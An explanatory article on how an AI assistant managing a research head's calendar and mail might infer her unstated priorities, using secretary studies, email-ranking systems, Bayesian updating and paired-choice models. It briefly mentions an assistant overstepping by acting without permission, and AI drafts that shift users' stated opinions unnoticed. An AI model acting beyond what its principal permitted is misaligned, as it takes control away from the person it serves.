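# How an AI assistant can infer unstated priorities and social rank in everyday delegated work

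## Acting on priorities nobody has stated

A personal assistant accepts and declines meetings, sorts and answers mail, books travel and runs errands on behalf of another person, called the principal. Most of this work needs no judgement about who matters more, but eventually two people will want the same hour of the principal's time. The assistant then needs the principal's priority ranking, the order in which the principal would serve people, tasks and obligations when they can't all be served. Principals rarely state this order. Human secretaries have always had to learn it from experience, and AI agents that read a person's mail and calendar now face the same task.

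Suppose Maya leads a research group and has an AI assistant running her calendar and mail. On Thursday at 15:00, a budget review called by her director conflicts with her weekly meeting with a doctoral student whose thesis is due in nine days. Meetings with these two people have conflicted four times before, and Maya kept the director's three times and the student's once. The assistant can also see that she has never moved a school meeting about her daughter. She has left no instructions for Thursday.

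The director came first in three of the four choices, but that may not reflect a rule. Four choices are very few, and the calendar records the outcomes but not the reasons.

### Rank, preference and obligation

The director outranks Maya, and Maya outranks the student. This is formal rank, a person's place in the organisation's chain of authority, and an assistant can usually read it off an organisation chart. The chart doesn't show how much Maya wants to serve each of them. She may find the hour with the student the best of her week and the budget review a chore. An obligation is something she owes someone whether or not she wants to do it, such as comments on a thesis before the deadline or an account of the group's spending. She can have obligations to people below her as well as above her, and to people who aren't on the chart. For example, Maya has never moved a meeting with her daughter's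 teacher, though the teacher has no rank in her institute and Maya may not enjoy the meetings at all.

Maya's priority ranking comes from all of these considerations together, so her choices in the four past clashes don't show which one decided them. Each explanation below fits those choices but leads to different behaviour later. If the assistant attributes the three choices for the director to formal rank, it will favour any senior person over the student, including a deputy director Maya has never met. If it attributes them to preference, it will favour this particular director for everything, even coffee. If Maya kept those meetings because she had to sign off figures at them, the director has no priority when there is nothing to sign off.

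### Why principals leave the ranking unstated

Writing down Maya's priorities would be tedious. If thirty people have some regular claim on her time, there are 435 pairs who might clash. Ranking the thirty would not settle those clashes, because the order changes with the business at hand. For *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners and then built simulated calendars for roles such as laboratory head and chief executive. The principles for deciding conflicts in those calendars included leadership duties, sensitivity to deadlines and the management of people. On Maya's Thursday, leadership duties favour the budget review, but the deadline favours the student. The software agents in the test could see the organisation chart and the user's earlier decisions, but never the principles. Maya's assistant is in roughly the same position.

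*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a paper on assistants that offer help unprompted, likewise treats a user's preferences as hidden, dependent on context and liable to change. The assistant has to infer which considerations matter in the current situation and what the user wants for each. It could not infer either from a list Maya wrote in January if it were helping her on a Thursday nine days before a thesis deadline.

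She might also be unable to write it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) attributes misalignment in AI agents partly to the fact that "human principals cannot fully articulate their preferences". In its experiment, people were asked to write a prompt telling an agent how to choose between lotteries for them, and this was compared with giving an agent their past choices. Lotteries consist of prizes and odds, so they are far simpler than calendars.

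Embarrassment is another reason people leave priorities unstated. A document that ranks a doctoral student below budget meetings, or the director below a school concert, is awkward to write and worse for the student or the director to find. People are wary even of letting a helper see the email that could reveal their priorities. *EmailValet* (Kokkalis, Köhn and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 585 US residents about sharing their inbox with a remote human assistant. About 38% would share nothing, and another 35% would share only messages they had picked by hand. Most of those willing to share part of their inbox wanted a filter to remove personal mail. For someone like Maya, that filter would hide the school correspondence that shows which commitments she never moves.

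People may tell a machine less about their goals than they would tell a person. In *A Collaborative Assistant for Email*, Gruen, Sidner and colleagues had participants work through their mail while talking to a researcher who shared control of the screen. The more the team asked participants to pretend the helper was a computer, the more they kept to low-level commands. They talked about their larger goals much more readily when the team told them to treat the researcher as a human helper who understood mail and calendars. The study is much older than today's language models, so people who chat with software every day may well be more forthcoming now.

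### How human assistants learn it

Researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to secretaries, as Erickson, Danis and colleagues (2008) complained. They studied administrative assistants together with their principals and managers to describe the assistants' work and skills. Other field studies tend to be small, but their evidence is quite specific.

Dabbish and Baker (2003), in *Administrative Assistants as Interruption Mediators*, interviewed six administrative assistants at one university, all with a reputation for doing the job well, who worked for deans or "star" faculty, and drew up 37 rules for deciding whether to let someone interrupt the boss. The assistant first ranks the caller or visitor on four levels. Family members and the university president are at the top, followed by very close colleagues such as co-authors, then other colleagues and students, and finally strangers.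 The assistant lets people at the top in at once if at all possible, and assumes that a close colleague's business is important. Students and strangers have to say what they want, and the assistant weighs who they are and how much the business matters to them. The assistant then considers how available the boss is. A do-not-disturb sign keeps out everyone but the top group, and a closed door or a meeting called at short notice also makes the assistant more reluctant to allow an interruption.

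A sick child and a meeting with the university president share the top level of this scale, so it plainly doesn't just follow the organisation chart. Parts of the scale held across the interviews, but an assistant has to learn other parts afresh for each boss, because bosses have different jobs and deal with different people. Applied to Maya, the scale would class a meeting with a graduate student as routine, then raise its priority because a thesis due in nine days matters a great deal to the student. Dabbish and Baker reported what expert assistants said about their own decisions and had only begun planning to compare those decisions with what the assistants' bosses wanted, so their study doesn't show how well such rules match bosses' wishes.

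Much of the learning takes place in conversation. At the large technology company where Gruen and colleagues watched managers and assistants at work, senior executives commonly had their assistants print out the day's mail and went through it with them page by page. The executive asked questions, dictated replies, handed over tasks and corrected the assistant's draft letters. Each correction taught the assistant something about what the executive cared about. The assistants also chose which messages needed attention, often ranked them by priority, and judged whether any justified an immediate interruption. A brief request often led to a long series of steps.

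Remote assistants find it harder to infer unstated priorities. For a week, three assistants hired online by Kokkalis and colleagues read 28 students' incoming mail and turned it into to-do lists. The assistants could see which suggested tasks a student accepted or declined, which tasks the student had added, and any introductory note about preferences. They could also ask the student questions. When one user declined a task made from a certain sender's mail, the assistant asked whether to keep making tasks from that sender, and the user said yes. Without asking, the assistant could easily have concluded that the sender did not matter. The students completed twice as many of their email tasks with this help as without it, so even strangers with a week of limited feedback could be useful.

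In these studies, the human assistants had wide discretion over what reached the boss and much less over what went out in the boss's name. The university gatekeepers turned people away on their own judgement. The executives' assistants drafted letters, but the executives approved them. The remote assistants could create tasks and read a limited number of messages, by default the latest 100, but the software stopped them from deleting anything. Li and colleagues suspect that human assistants' picture of their boss's wishes also drifts over time because the signals are so sparse, though they offer this as motivation for their work, not as a finding.

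### What personal agents can now see and do

Software that learns its user's scheduling habits goes back to the 1990s, but the agents of 2026 can do much more. Muse, which Meta launched in September, runs on its own computer in the cloud. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, users choose which apps it connects to and whether it may only read their mail or also send it. It can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate, and keep working after the user has closed the app. It also remembers details that a person mentioned only once, such as friends' dietary restrictions, and can recall them before sending dinner invitations. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and users can inspect a full record of its actions or tell it to forget something. It can also connect to health information, according to Albergotti's *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (2026).

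OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in the same month. They can schedule meetings and arrange travel, as CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported. Each dot has its own computer, works through the apps the user connects and starts out with what ChatGPT remembers of the user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Users decide what it may do alone and can pause it. In December OpenAI extended Dots to a cheaper subscription. It promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they "learn what matters to you" and find ways to help before anyone asks. In one of the examples given there, which is close to Maya's problem, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts.

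These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and an agent that can read a calendar doesn't necessarily know the priorities behind it. Even with all of Maya's data, an agent would still find three meetings kept for the director and one for the student.

People seem willing to hand over this kind of work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of how people want AI involved in everyday tasks, found that 76.8% of responses about scheduling appointments asked for the AI to carry out the task by itself. Yet many responses across the study reserved consequential decisions or final approval for the human. Maya's Thursday involves both, because moving a meeting is routine but turning down her director or a student near a deadline is consequential. An assistant that guesses her ranking correctly can still overstep by doing something she has not permitted.

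### Revising a guess and weighing a mistake

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a guess in the light of evidence. It starts with a probability for each possible explanation. It multiplies each one by how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With only two explanations, odds make the sum easier:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under explanation A ÷ its probability under explanation B)

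Suppose the assistant considers two explanations of Maya's conduct. Explanation A is that she puts the director first as a rule and keeps the director's meeting in nine clashes out of ten. Explanation B is that she decides afresh each time and keeps the director's meeting in half the clashes. Both figures are assumed for illustration. The assistant starts with even odds. Each time Maya keeps the director's meeting, the assistant multiplies the odds on A by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8. Each time she keeps the student's, it multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2.

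| Evidence so far | Odds on A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| Director's meeting kept once | 1.80 | 64% |
| Kept twice | 3.24 | 76% |
| Kept three times | 5.83 | 85% |
| Student's meeting kept once as well | 1.17 | 54% |

The order of the four choices makes no difference to the last line. One choice in the student's favour nearly cancels three in the director's, because it would be rare if Maya really followed the rule. So the assistant has learned almost nothing from the four clashes about which explanation is right. If it had started out 80% sure of A, perhaps because most people defer to their directors, it would now be 82% sure, and nearly all of that confidence would come from the starting assumption. The result also depends on the assumption that following the rule means favouring the director in nine clashes out of ten. If the figure is eight in ten, an assistant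 that starts from even odds ends at 62%.

Before taking the thesis deadline into account, the assistant estimates the chance that Maya would keep the budget review on Thursday by averaging over the two explanations. This gives 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.5, or about 72%.

Whether the assistant should cancel the student's meeting also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the principal, by the principal's own standards. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a correct choice scores 0. Wrongly cancelling the student's meeting scores −10, since there is time for at most one more weekly meeting before the thesis is due. Wrongly missing the budget review scores −3, if Maya can send her figures and read the minutes afterwards. Cancelling the student's meeting then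 has an expected utility of 0.28 × −10, or −2.8, and missing the review has an expected utility of 0.72 × −3, or about −2.2. On these invented numbers, the assistant does better to keep the student's meeting, although it thinks that Maya would more probably have kept the budget review. If both mistakes were equally bad, it would keep the review.

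## What everyday behaviour reveals and hides

The four clashes in Maya's calendar are a small part of what her assistant can see. Over the same months she opened some messages and left others unread, answered a few within minutes, accepted and moved dozens of meetings, and rewrote drafts. Researchers who build recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, call this evidence implicit feedback because it comes from behaviour rather than stated ratings. Maya produces far more of this evidence than clashes, but each piece is usually weak. Suppose she answers the people who matter most to her within an hour 60% of the time, and everyone else 50% of the time. A reply within an hour then multiplies the odds that the sender is one of those people by only 1.2.

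### What each signal could mean

A fast reply suggests that the sender ranks high, but it may also mean that the question was easy or that the message arrived while Maya was holding her phone. The thesis chapter her student sent on Monday takes four hours to read, so she may answer it last that week even if she cares about it most. Delay is a better guide when the assistant compares messages that need about the same amount of work.

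Opening a message is weaker evidence of its importance than answering it. When Google launched Priority Inbox, a Gmail feature that sorts mail by importance, its *Email Overload?* (2010) explained that messages a person opens and answers are probably more important than those they skip. But Maya also opens mail out of curiosity, and she leaves some unopened because the subject line contains all she needs, such as a new room number.

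Meetings take more time than clicks, so how Maya handles them ought to reveal more about her priorities. Accepting an invitation commits an hour, but she may accept simply because the hour was free. She may decline because she is travelling or because a colleague can go instead. People move whichever meeting is easiest to move, so even a moved meeting, which looks like the clearest sign that something else came first, can mislead. If the director's calendar is full for three weeks and the student is in the building every day, Maya could keep the director's meeting three times out of four while ranking the two people equally. The assistant should therefore check what happened to the meetings she moved, since a student who got the same hour on Friday lost very little.

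Edits to drafts are richer evidence, because Maya shows what she wanted as well as what she didn't. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an assistant can learn from an edit. It can imitate the finished text, compare that text with the draft, and use the amount of rewriting to measure how bad the draft was. People often repair a draft only partly, so it is safer to conclude that Maya preferred her version to the original than that her version was ideal.

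Whom a user adds or removes says more about her priorities than how she words a greeting. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that plans outreach and drafts the emails, handles the two kinds of edit separately. When a user edits a plan, a language model summarises who was removed and who stayed. When the user edits an email, the model learns only from changes of style and ignores content such as dates. Even a removed name is ambiguous, since Maya might take the deputy director off an invitation because the deputy is on leave.

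Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tested how well an assistant can learn a user's preferences from edits alone. After each substantial edit, their method, CIPHER, uses a language model to write a short description of a preference that would explain the edit. For a new task, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier situations, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the drafting instructions. GPT-4 played the user, with hidden preferences that changed with the situation, such as an informal tone for friends and a respectful one for superiors. Over 200 rounds of email writing, the best version of CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 73% compared with an assistant that learned nothing. On a second task, summarising documents, methods that learned a single preference for all situations led to more editing than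 no learning.

The version whose emails needed the least editing matched the correct hidden preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An assistant can evidently write acceptable drafts well before it can reliably identify the preferences that make them acceptable.

An explicit correction leaves the assistant less to guess. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that when models revised answers using a user's criticism, a larger share of the improvements concerned substance rather than style than when they revised without it. The scope of a correction can still be unclear. If Maya says "not this Thursday", she may be stating a rule or an exception. Similarly, the student who declined a task from one sender's mail still wanted tasks from that sender. Corrections also tend to follow mistakes, so the assistant seldom hears about the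 guesses it got right.

An AI assistant can easily mistake a user's silence for approval. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked UK adults to edit AI-written paragraphs until they reflected the writers' own political opinions. The writers made changes only 23% of the time. Yet readers judged the AI-assisted paragraphs more extreme than those the same people had written alone, a distortion that most of the writers said they did not want. Warning them about it in advance did not make them edit more. In 63% of cases, the writers preferred the AI's version to one they had already written, so laziness alone does not explain why they edited so little.

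People also send many AI-drafted business replies without editing them, though these are less personal than political opinions. In a small study of mobile email, *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), participants composed 30% of their messages entirely from AI suggestions and made no edits afterwards. Suppose Maya's assistant drafts a note putting off the student because of the budget review, and she sends it unchanged. She found the note good enough to send, but she may not have considered whether the review should come first.

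### Separating preference from confidence

Television companies have a similar problem, because they know what a household watched but not what it liked. In 2008, Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, proposed a way to handle this, using four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 set-top boxes. For each viewer and programme they recorded a preference *p*, which is 1 if the person watched the programme and 0 otherwise. They also gave each preference a confidence:

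c = 1 + αr

Here *r* is the number of times the person watched the programme, and α controls how quickly confidence grows. A value of 40 worked well. A programme watched once then has a confidence of 41, one watched halfway through has 21, and one never watched has 1. (For the television data, where some counts ran into the hundreds, they used a logarithmic version that grows more slowly.)

The system describes every viewer and every programme with a list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict *p*. It adjusts the numbers to minimise the total of c × (p − prediction)² plus a penalty for large numbers. An error about a programme watched once therefore counts 41 times as much as an equal error about one never watched. The system treats not watching a programme as only slight evidence of no interest, because the viewer may never have heard of it or may have been watching something else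 at the time. A little evidence from similar programmes can outweigh this.

A high count raises the assistant's confidence that a preference exists, but doesn't raise the preference itself. Someone may watch a fairly pleasant series every week and their favourite film only once. Maya hears from her director daily and from her daughter's school twice a term, so the assistant can be more confident that the director matters to her than that the school does, but it can't conclude that the director matters more. Both have a preference of 1, so these values can't settle a clash between them. To do that, the assistant needs a choice model, a formula for the probability that she picks one option over another.

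Even watching can mislead, because the television may be on while the viewer sleeps. Hu and colleagues therefore discounted programmes that followed one another without a change of channel, so that the third counted half and the fifth almost nothing. An assistant should discount Maya's recurring meetings in a similar way. If she accepted a weekly committee two years ago and has attended out of habit ever since, her hundredth attendance adds very little evidence about her priorities.

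To test the method, Hu and colleagues ranked all the programmes for each viewer, then checked the positions of those the viewer watched for the first time the following week. On average these were 8.56% of the way down the list, compared with 10.49% when the system used preferences without confidence weights and 16.46% when it ranked by popularity alone. They suggested giving different kinds of non-viewing different confidence levels, though they had not yet done so. Maya's assistant could do this with unanswered mail, treating a message that arrived during her flight as weaker evidence of low priority than one she left unanswered through a quiet afternoon.

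### Priority Inbox

Gmail had to rank mail for millions of people who disagreed about what was important. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, defines importance as the probability that a user will act on a message within a certain time after delivery, given a chance to see it. Opening the message, replying to it and correcting its label by hand count as actions. The time window begins less than a day after delivery and ends some days later. If Maya has not used Gmail since a message arrived, the system learns nothing from her failure to answer. It also learns nothing from a reply sent after the window closes, so her careful response to a thesis chapter might never count.

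The system used several hundred features of each message. Some were social, such as the percentage of a sender's mail that the recipient reads. Others covered recent terms in the subject line, whether the user had started the thread, and labels the user's own filters had applied. A shared model, trained on everyone's mail, turned the features into a score. A personal model added a second score that captured only how this user differed from the rest, and the system converted the total *s* into a probability:

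p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the shared model gives a long message from Maya's student a score of −0.4, which by itself means a 40% chance that Maya will act on it. If her personal model adds 1.2 because she usually reads this student's mail, the total is 0.8 and the chance rises to 69%. The personal model can start with very little data because the shared model covers what most people have in common. A manual correction changed the personal model more than an ordinary click did.

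Google still had to decide how high a score made a message "important". Users differed greatly in how much mail they wanted labelled that way, and the engineers could not work out the right amount from behaviour, so they let people adjust the threshold. When someone kept marking messages as important, or kept marking them as unimportant, the system shifted that person's threshold at once.

Priority Inbox's predictions matched its own definition of importance about 80% of the time, give or take 5 points. Many of its apparent mistakes were messages that people read but admitted were unimportant. The shared model misclassified 45% of 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand. Adding personal models reduced this to 38%, and adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31%. People mostly mark a message when the system has got it wrong, so these rates overstate the errors on ordinary mail, but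 personalisation clearly helped. The personal thresholds, which users set through direct feedback, helped about as much as the models of their behaviour.

Roughly 2,000 Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail, and 13% less time reading unimportant mail, than colleagues who received similar amounts of mail but didn't use it. Google later reported a bigger difference for the public in *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010), with typical users spending 15% less time reading email than Gmail users without the feature. People who turn on such a feature may already be stricter about their mail, so the feature itself may not have saved all of that time.

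### Labelling mail with language models

Priority Inbox learned a lot from behaviour but little from what messages meant. Newer systems often have the opposite strength. *Argo* (Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for company mail that reads the text and assigns five labels: a priority from 1 to 5, and whether the message is urgent, needs a reply, needs some other action or needs a meeting.

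A large language model could do all of this, but Ray and colleagues estimate that using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would cost $5–10 billion a month at current email volumes. Argo first sends each message to a small model to get its priority. If that model's confidence is too low, Argo tries a larger one, and so on. A cheap classifier handles the four yes-or-no labels. On three public collections of email, this approach cost 148 to 167 times less than GPT-4.1, with very little loss of quality.

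Ray and colleagues measured quality as agreement with GPT-4.1's labels, which they treated as correct. They did not check those labels against what the recipients thought important, and they left feedback from individual users to future work. Argo can use a user's formal rank, but only to decide whose labels may be delayed or produced by a cheaper model at busy times.

Maya's student might write, "Any chance of ten minutes this week?" The message doesn't mention the thesis deadline, so someone reading only that would reasonably call it routine. Maya's calendar and earlier replies could correct that impression. But if a sender she usually ignores has a sudden emergency, a model could spot it from the text of the message. An assistant with access to both the messages and Maya's records should use both, then check its labels against Maya's own judgement, because another model may make the same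 mistakes.

### When position decides what gets answered

Maya can only answer messages she has noticed. If her assistant puts the director's mail at the top of a morning list and the student's mail fifth, she will answer the director more often even if she ranks them equally. Search engineers call this position bias. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) models the chance that someone looks at the item in place *k* as (1/k)^η, where η sets how steeply attention falls. When η is 1, people always look at the first item and look at the fifth 20% of the time.

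Joachims and colleagues developed a correction in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016). The chance that a person sees an item is its propensity, and the method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each click by that number. As *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains, a click near the bottom of a list then counts for more than a click at the top. Suppose each sender appears on Maya's list 40 times:

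| Sender | Place | Answers | Chance Maya saw it | Weighted answers | Estimated rate if seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 1st | 20 | 1.0 | 20 ÷ 1.0 = 20 | 50% |
| Student | 5th | 6 | 0.2 | 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 | 75% |

The director leads by more than three to one in the raw counts, but the student leads once the rates are corrected. This reversal depends heavily on the assumed 0.2. If Maya sees the fifth item 40% of the time instead, the student's rate falls to 37.5% and the director leads again. The estimate is also unstable because each answer to the student counts as five, so one more or one fewer would change the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

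Real propensities can vary much less with rank than the formula suggests. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) derived weights from a web search engine's logs. They rose from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth, where the formula with η at 1 would give 10. According to the paper, search logs mix position bias with other distortions, including invalid clicks and deliberate manipulation.

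One way to measure propensity is to shuffle a small share of results and see how clicks change, but this makes the list worse for the person using it. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search* (Bendersky, 2018) offers a way to estimate the bias without shuffling. Personal mail is especially difficult because the usual click models need many clicks on each pair of query and document, as Bendersky (2016) points out in *Learning to Rank with Selection Bias in Personal Search*. Only Maya can click on her student's message, whereas millions of people may click the same web page.

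Messages Maya left unanswered also need a correction. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?*, developed a weighting for both clicks and non-clicks and found that it improved search in Gmail. Maya left 34 of the student's 40 messages unanswered, but under the assumed propensity she never saw 32 of them, so the assistant should hardly count those 32 against the student.

These weights cannot recover a preference for something Maya had no chance of seeing, because its propensity is zero and dividing by zero is impossible. If the assistant archives all mail from a visiting researcher, it will never find out that Maya would have answered. This is one way a wrong guess can persist, because the assistant learns from a record that its own sorting created.

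### Impulse and considered preference

Suppose the assistant has corrected for all of this and knows exactly which messages Maya saw and answered. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that such a record could still misrepresent what she wants. Their example is a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill it, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

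Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as having an impulsive self and a considered self. As the person goes through a stream of items, each item may catch the impulsive self, which then moves straight on to the next. The considered self decides whether to stop only when impulse doesn't take over. They treat the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones.

In a hypothetical example, Maya answers mail on two evenings. Each reply she wants to send is worth 3 to her and takes time worth 1, so she gains 2. On Monday she sends five such replies and gains 10. On Tuesday she sends two, then three more on impulse that take the same time but are worth nothing to her. Her total gain on Tuesday is 4 − 3 = 1, although the log shows five replies for both evenings.

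An extension of the model applies to loud senders, such as those who write in capitals or send repeated reminders. It assumes that a person looks over several options in random order and takes the first that appeals to impulse, choosing the best option only if none does. Suppose each message in Maya's inbox has a 10% chance of triggering an impulsive reply. She would then choose on impulse 27% of the time with three messages in view (1 − 0.9³) and 65% of the time with ten. An assistant that learned from those replies would rank the loudest senders highest and show her their messages even more often.

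Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking for evidence beyond the behaviour itself. A platform can survey some users to see whether heavier users are happier with it, or check whether people return less often as their sessions grow longer. It can also introduce breaks. If people leave as soon as they are interrupted, impulse was probably keeping them there. Maya's assistant could, with her agreement, hold the loud senders' mail until noon for a week. If she goes looking for it before then, she probably cares about it.

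Quick replies can reflect considered priorities. A colleague who sends three reminders may have a real deadline, and answering an impatient director promptly may be a sensible decision that Maya would defend. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that impulse and considered preference often agree, and that a platform would be wrong to assume everything people find hard to stop using is bad for them.

Another objection is that people are poor judges of their own motives, so asking them may not help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imagined emails and asked which they would rather have an AI draft. Participants later ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no measurable effect on their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the email would take to write. A rule based on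 their stated rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all factors equally and 61.3% for one that used weights taken from behaviour.

These differences are small, and participants had ranked effort almost as high as urgency. The study also scored each rule by how well it predicted choices. If Maya answers loud senders on impulse, weights learned from her behaviour will predict those replies very well, even if she regrets them. Lai and colleagues found that participants mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the reasons they gave alongside individual choices, but in 66% of their reflections afterwards. So Maya's assistant would probably learn more by asking whether she was glad to have answered a particular message this morning than by asking what generally matters to her.

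## Estimating a ranking from a few choices

When Maya keeps one meeting and moves another, she gives something up, so the choice bears on her ranking more directly than a count of replies does. A choice model turns such decisions into numbers. The usual one for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, although *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) traces it back to at least 1929. The probability that Maya picks option i over option j is

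P(i over j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j)))

where u_i and u_j are the utilities of the two options to her. Only the gap between them matters. With no gap, the probability is 50%. A gap of one unit gives 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. Maya can therefore pick the option she values less, but she rarely does so when the gap is wide.

Thirty utilities, one per person, are enough to predict every clash among thirty people, including clashes that have never happened. If the director is one unit above the student and the student is one unit above a visiting researcher, the predicted chance that Maya keeps the director's meeting over the visitor's is 88%. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows that some comparisons cannot be estimated from the record. If the student and the visitor have each lost every clash with the director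 and have never clashed with each other, any probability that the student would win a clash with the visitor fits the record equally well.

### Three choices out of four

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that Maya ranks the director one unit above the student, and 0.5 that she ranks the student one unit above the director. With a one-unit gap, she keeps the higher-ranked person's meeting with probability 0.731. Maya kept the director's meeting three times and the student's once. If the director ranks higher, the probability of those choices is 0.731³ × 0.269, or 0.105. If the student ranks higher, it is 0.269³ × 0.731, or 0.014. The first figure is about 7.4 times the second, so the probability that the director ranks higher rises from 0.5 to 7.4 ÷ 8.4, or about 0.88.

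Earlier, the same four choices left the assistant only 54% sure that Maya follows a "director first" rule. That calculation compared the rule with having no fixed order, whereas this one assumes that Maya ranks either the director or the student higher and estimates which. If the assistant adds a third hypothesis, that she values them equally, and starts with all three equally likely, the probability that she ranks the director higher drops to 58%. The probability that she values them equally is 34%, and the probability that she ranks the student higher is 8%.

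The 0.88 also depends on the size of the gap between the two people. It falls to 0.73 if the gap is half a unit and rises to 0.98 if it is two units. An assistant that assumes Maya chooses very consistently will infer a lot from each choice, so it should also estimate how consistent she is. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) reports that, in a film-recommendation test, adjusting the assumed consistency of choices and the permitted range of preferences raised a Bayesian recommender's success rate from 29% to 42%.

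Maya sometimes goes against her own ranking, so the assistant should be less sure about Thursday than the 88% it assigns to the ranking. The chance that she keeps the budget review is 0.88 × 0.73 + 0.12 × 0.27, or about 68%. Under the earlier assumptions about how bad each mistake would be, the assistant should cancel the student's meeting only if that chance is above 77%.

These estimates count every decision for the director as a sign that Maya valued that meeting more, even if she chose it because the student's was easier to move or for some other reason. Butler and Whelan describe how sports statisticians correct for one such distortion by adding a term for home advantage. A meeting already on the calendar may have a similar advantage over a new one. If that advantage is worth one unit and Maya kept the existing meeting in all four clashes, the probability that the director ranks higher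 falls from 88% to 76%.

### More options and more detail

Sometimes three things compete for the same hour. The Plackett–Luce model, which *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) traces to work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975, extends the formula:

P(i) = e^(u_i) ÷ (the sum of e^u over all the options)

With the director at 1 and the student and visitor at 0, the probabilities are 58%, 21% and 21%. For a full ranking, the model assumes Maya picks her first choice, then picks again from those left, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains. The order director, student, visitor has probability 0.58 × 0.5, or 29%.

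In this model, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. This is convenient because, as *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) points out, nobody needs to know whether the person ranked only these options or ranked them as part of a longer list. The model goes wrong when two options are nearly the same. Suppose Maya could attend the budget review in person or by video. If the assistant enters these as two options with a utility of 1 each, the student's chance falls from 27% to 16%, though nothing about the student has changed.

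Maya chooses between meetings, and a meeting has a topic, a deadline and a time of day as well as attendees. The assistant can build its utility from these features, giving each a weight and adding up the ones that apply. Here is Thursday's clash with invented weights:

| Feature | Weight | Budget review | Student's meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director attends | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Topic is the group's budget | 0.5 | Yes | No |
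| Deadline within two weeks | 1.2 | No | Yes |
| Afternoon | −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Utility | | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The gap of 0.3 gives the review a 57% chance. The time of day cancels out because both meetings are at 15:00. If the director wanted to discuss something other than the budget, the gap would be −0.2 and the student would be slightly ahead.

When the assistant weighs features of requests, it can also learn from Maya's choices about other people. If she once put off a sponsor to help a postdoc two days before a submission, that is evidence that she gives deadlines a high weight, which raises the student's priority on Thursday. But if every past meeting with the director was about the budget, the assistant can infer only the sum of the first two weights, so it can't tell how she would treat the director's invitation to coffee.

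*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a way to learn more from each choice. After someone picks an option, the system lists in plain language what it would infer about each feature, and the person confirms, removes or edits each statement. Maya could remove "you put the director first" and keep "you put the budget first". Her choices alone could not separate those two weights if the director and the budget always appeared together.

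### Starting from other people

An assistant that has just started working with Maya has not seen any of her choices, but it may know how other heads of research groups behave. With a hierarchical prior, it starts its estimate for a new person at the average for similar people or roles, and allows for as much variation around that average as those people showed. Suppose 80% of research heads put the director above a student. If the assistant starts at 80% instead of 50%, Maya's four choices raise the probability that she does the same to 97%. In an institute where only 20% of research heads put the director first, the same four choices raise it to 65%.

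Now suppose Maya is an exception, and three of the four clashes went to the student. An assistant that started at 80% would now give the director a 35% chance of ranking higher, so it would have mostly corrected its first guess. An assistant that started at 98% would still be 87% sure that the director ranks higher. With so few clashes, that mistake could last a long time.

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, found that starting from an average of earlier users can work worse than learning about each user from scratch. They simulated students who each asked a tutor 24 questions and picked one of two answers to each, written in different teaching styles. On a scale where showing random pairs of answers scores 0 and always showing the best two scores 100, learning about each student from scratch scored 30. Two methods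 that started every new student from an average learned from earlier students scored 23.

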